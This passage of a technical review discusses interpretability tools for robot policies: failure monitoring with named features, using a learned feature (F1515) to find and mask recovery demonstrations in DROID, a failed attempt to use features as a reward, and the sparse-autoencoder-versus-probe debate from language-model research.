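If the gripper closes short of the bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND is meant to tell these apart. Because the basic score is a sum, it splits exactly into one part for each input:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here z̄ is the average over successful frames and s̄ is the score of that average. Suppose a feature for "bowl grasped" is normally on in 60% of recent frames, has been off throughout this rollout, and has a weight of −3. It adds −3 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.8 to the score. If "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and has been on in 50% of frames instead of the usual 10%, it adds 0.8. The missing grasp is then the larger reason for the alarm. (This exact split isn't available for the π0.5 result on LIBERO, where the monitor with named features used decision trees.)

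A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turns the record into a short note without any video input. On OpenVLA, its answers about the grasp, the hold and the motion matched the record 85 to 89% of the time. But it named the correct failure type, as judged by the simulator, in only 15 of 48 cases, compared with 16 for a fixed rule applied to the same record. On π0.5 in simulation, the model was right 33% of the time and the rule 36%. On the cup task, the model named 4 of 10 failures correctly but called only one or two of the eight successful attempts normal.

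Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that distinguish one failure from another. Some disagreement with the simulator might also be legitimate, because the note describes what the policy represented and the simulator records what happened. For example, a policy may represent a bowl as grasped when the hand is empty. Without a separate test of what the policy represented, a wrong note and a correct note about a mistaken policy can't be told apart.

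The alarm also doesn't use any unlabelled features. If some of them predict failures, they would be the obvious place to look for causes that aren't on the list.

### Finding the data that taught a behaviour

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* has the strongest result for learned features. F1515, a three-dimensional block in layer 9 of π0.5, is active when the robot misses a grasp and recovers. The researchers used F1515 to find the demonstrations that teach recovery, then trained new policies that couldn't learn from them.

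Before scanning DROID, people had to label examples and set the thresholds for counting the block as active. They labelled 81 time steps of recovery from failed grasps and 25 of successful grasps in their own recordings of a physical robot. F1515 was active on 56 of the 81 and none of the 25. The scan of all of DROID flagged 4,866 of 74,604 episodes (6.5%), and the median flagged recovery lasted 1.1 seconds.

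They then fine-tuned π0.5 on DROID and ignored the training error on every chunk of actions that overlapped a flagged moment. This masked 1.38% of the action tokens and left the images unchanged. To test recovery, they had a person close the gripper before it had grasped anything and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The policy has no memory, so it can't distinguish this from an ordinary missed grasp.

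Three other methods used the same labelled moments to choose which frames to mask. "Difference of means" uses a supervised direction that separates recovery frames from others. "Nearest neighbours" compares each frame with the labelled ones, and "influence" estimates which training frames most affected the policy's actions during recovery. Every method selected the same number of frames.

| How the masked data were chosen | Time to reopen | Task success | Time to complete task |
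|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 3.13 s | 90% | 12.13 s |
| At random | 4.34 s | 100% | 10.15 s |
| Difference of means | 5.01 s | 65% | 17.49 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.45 s | 100% | 12.82 s |
| Influence | 5.74 s | 100% | 11.12 s |
| F1515 | 12.93 s | 100% | 11.79 s |

Masking with F1515 made the robot take about four times as long to reopen its gripper, and it still completed all 20 ordinary trials. These figures come from the paper's table, which covers 15 reopening trials per method. The text describes five trials and reports a larger effect, an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds. Both versions show the same direction and rough size of effect, but the paper doesn't explain why they differ.

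The abstract's claim that the behaviour was removed is too strong, because the robot still reopened its gripper after 13 seconds on average. Each method also had only one training run. Random masking alone added more than a second, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise, though the seven-second gap over the next-best method is harder to explain that way.

It's less clear that the dictionary alone explains F1515's better result. The difference-of-means and nearest-neighbour methods used one averaged vector per frame, while F1515 came from a dictionary trained on separate tokens. If the recovery signal is strong at a few tokens but weak in the average, a probe on separate tokens might have done just as well.

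I would also hesitate to call this discovery.

The researchers already had the concept of recovery and labelled examples of it, then found a feature that matched. The feature let them search 75,000 episodes using about a hundred labelled time steps.

### Using features as a reward

A feature that correlates with success might also be useful as a training signal, since a robot normally learns whether it succeeded only at the end of a rollout. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested this on Octo-Base, a policy that generates actions by diffusion. The policy's features tracked tasks and their phases, and some correlated with success in a small pilot.

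The researchers built a reward from these features. Without further training, they had the policy propose several chunks of actions and carried out the one with the highest reward. The chosen chunks scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded from only one of four starting seeds, the same as with random chunks or random features. The unmodified policy succeeded from all four, and the researchers' sampling procedure without the reward succeeded from three.

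Four seeds are far too few to measure a success rate. If two methods were equally good, a gap at least as large as three against one in the same direction would still appear about a quarter of the time. The result is best read as a warning, and it isn't evidence in favour of probes, because the researchers report no reward built from a probe. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it, and a probe's estimate could fail in the same way.

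The masking experiment avoided this problem because it used F1515 to pick moments from a fixed set of recordings and did not search for actions that would raise F1515's activity.

### The same dispute over language models

Researchers who study language models debated this question earlier and with more data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, and others on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the two answers.

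Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether dictionary probes help when someone has to choose among methods, as they would in practice. For each of 113 questions, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on new data, first with only the ordinary methods available and then with dictionary probes added. Dictionary probes did best on validation data for 14 of the questions, but adding them slightly lowered the average score on new data. Adding them also didn't help when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, where the researchers had expected an advantage.

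That makes the F1515 result more surprising, because it seems to show an advantage with very few labels. One possible reason is that Kantamneni and colleagues gave both methods the same token, while the robot researchers averaged the tokens for two of their supervised baselines.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because of negative results of this kind. They argue that the negative results all concern known concepts, which a researcher specifies and then detects or steers. A dictionary is at a disadvantage there because its features are computed from the activation and can't contain more information than the activation does.

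They argue that dictionaries are useful when nobody knows what to look for, because dictionaries produce a list of candidate concepts. In one of their examples, researchers trained an autoencoder on news headlines, picked the features that predicted how many readers would click, and had a language model describe them. An unreliable feature does less harm here because, once it has suggested a concept, people can label the headlines for that concept themselves and check whether it predicts clicks without using the feature.

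The distinction between known and unknown concepts isn't perfectly clear-cut. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using sparse autoencoders to find mislabelled data and misleading correlations, which is a kind of discovery, and simple methods gave similar results. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Peng and colleagues cite newer work in which autoencoders do better on known concepts too. They also acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts.

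Prompting is a strong alternative to steering in language models, which developers train to follow instructions, but this evidence carries over badly to robots. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' tests, a written prompt hardly changed how high π0.5 lifted an object. For robots, the main baseline for steering with unlabelled features should be a steering direction fitted to labels.

### No matched comparison so far

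No robot study covered here has compared the two approaches on fully equal terms. Ahmed and colleagues come closest for steering, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* comes closest for choosing training data, but the second comparison changes both the method and the choice of tokens. Grant and colleagues used both autoencoders and linear probes in a smaller version of their study, with three policies and more than 25,000 rollouts, but they aimed to learn how policies combine vision and language rather than to compare the tools.

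For known concepts, researchers could copy Kantamneni and colleagues' design. They would give supervised probes and sparse autoencoders the same layer, tokens and labelled episodes, then test both on new scenes, using rollouts to test steering. Testing discovery needs a different experiment, in which one group would inspect dictionary features and another would spend the same time with only the videos and principal components. Each group would write down concepts that weren't on the original list, and other people would label those concepts in new episodes. The researchers could then count how many of each group's concepts help predict what the policy does next.
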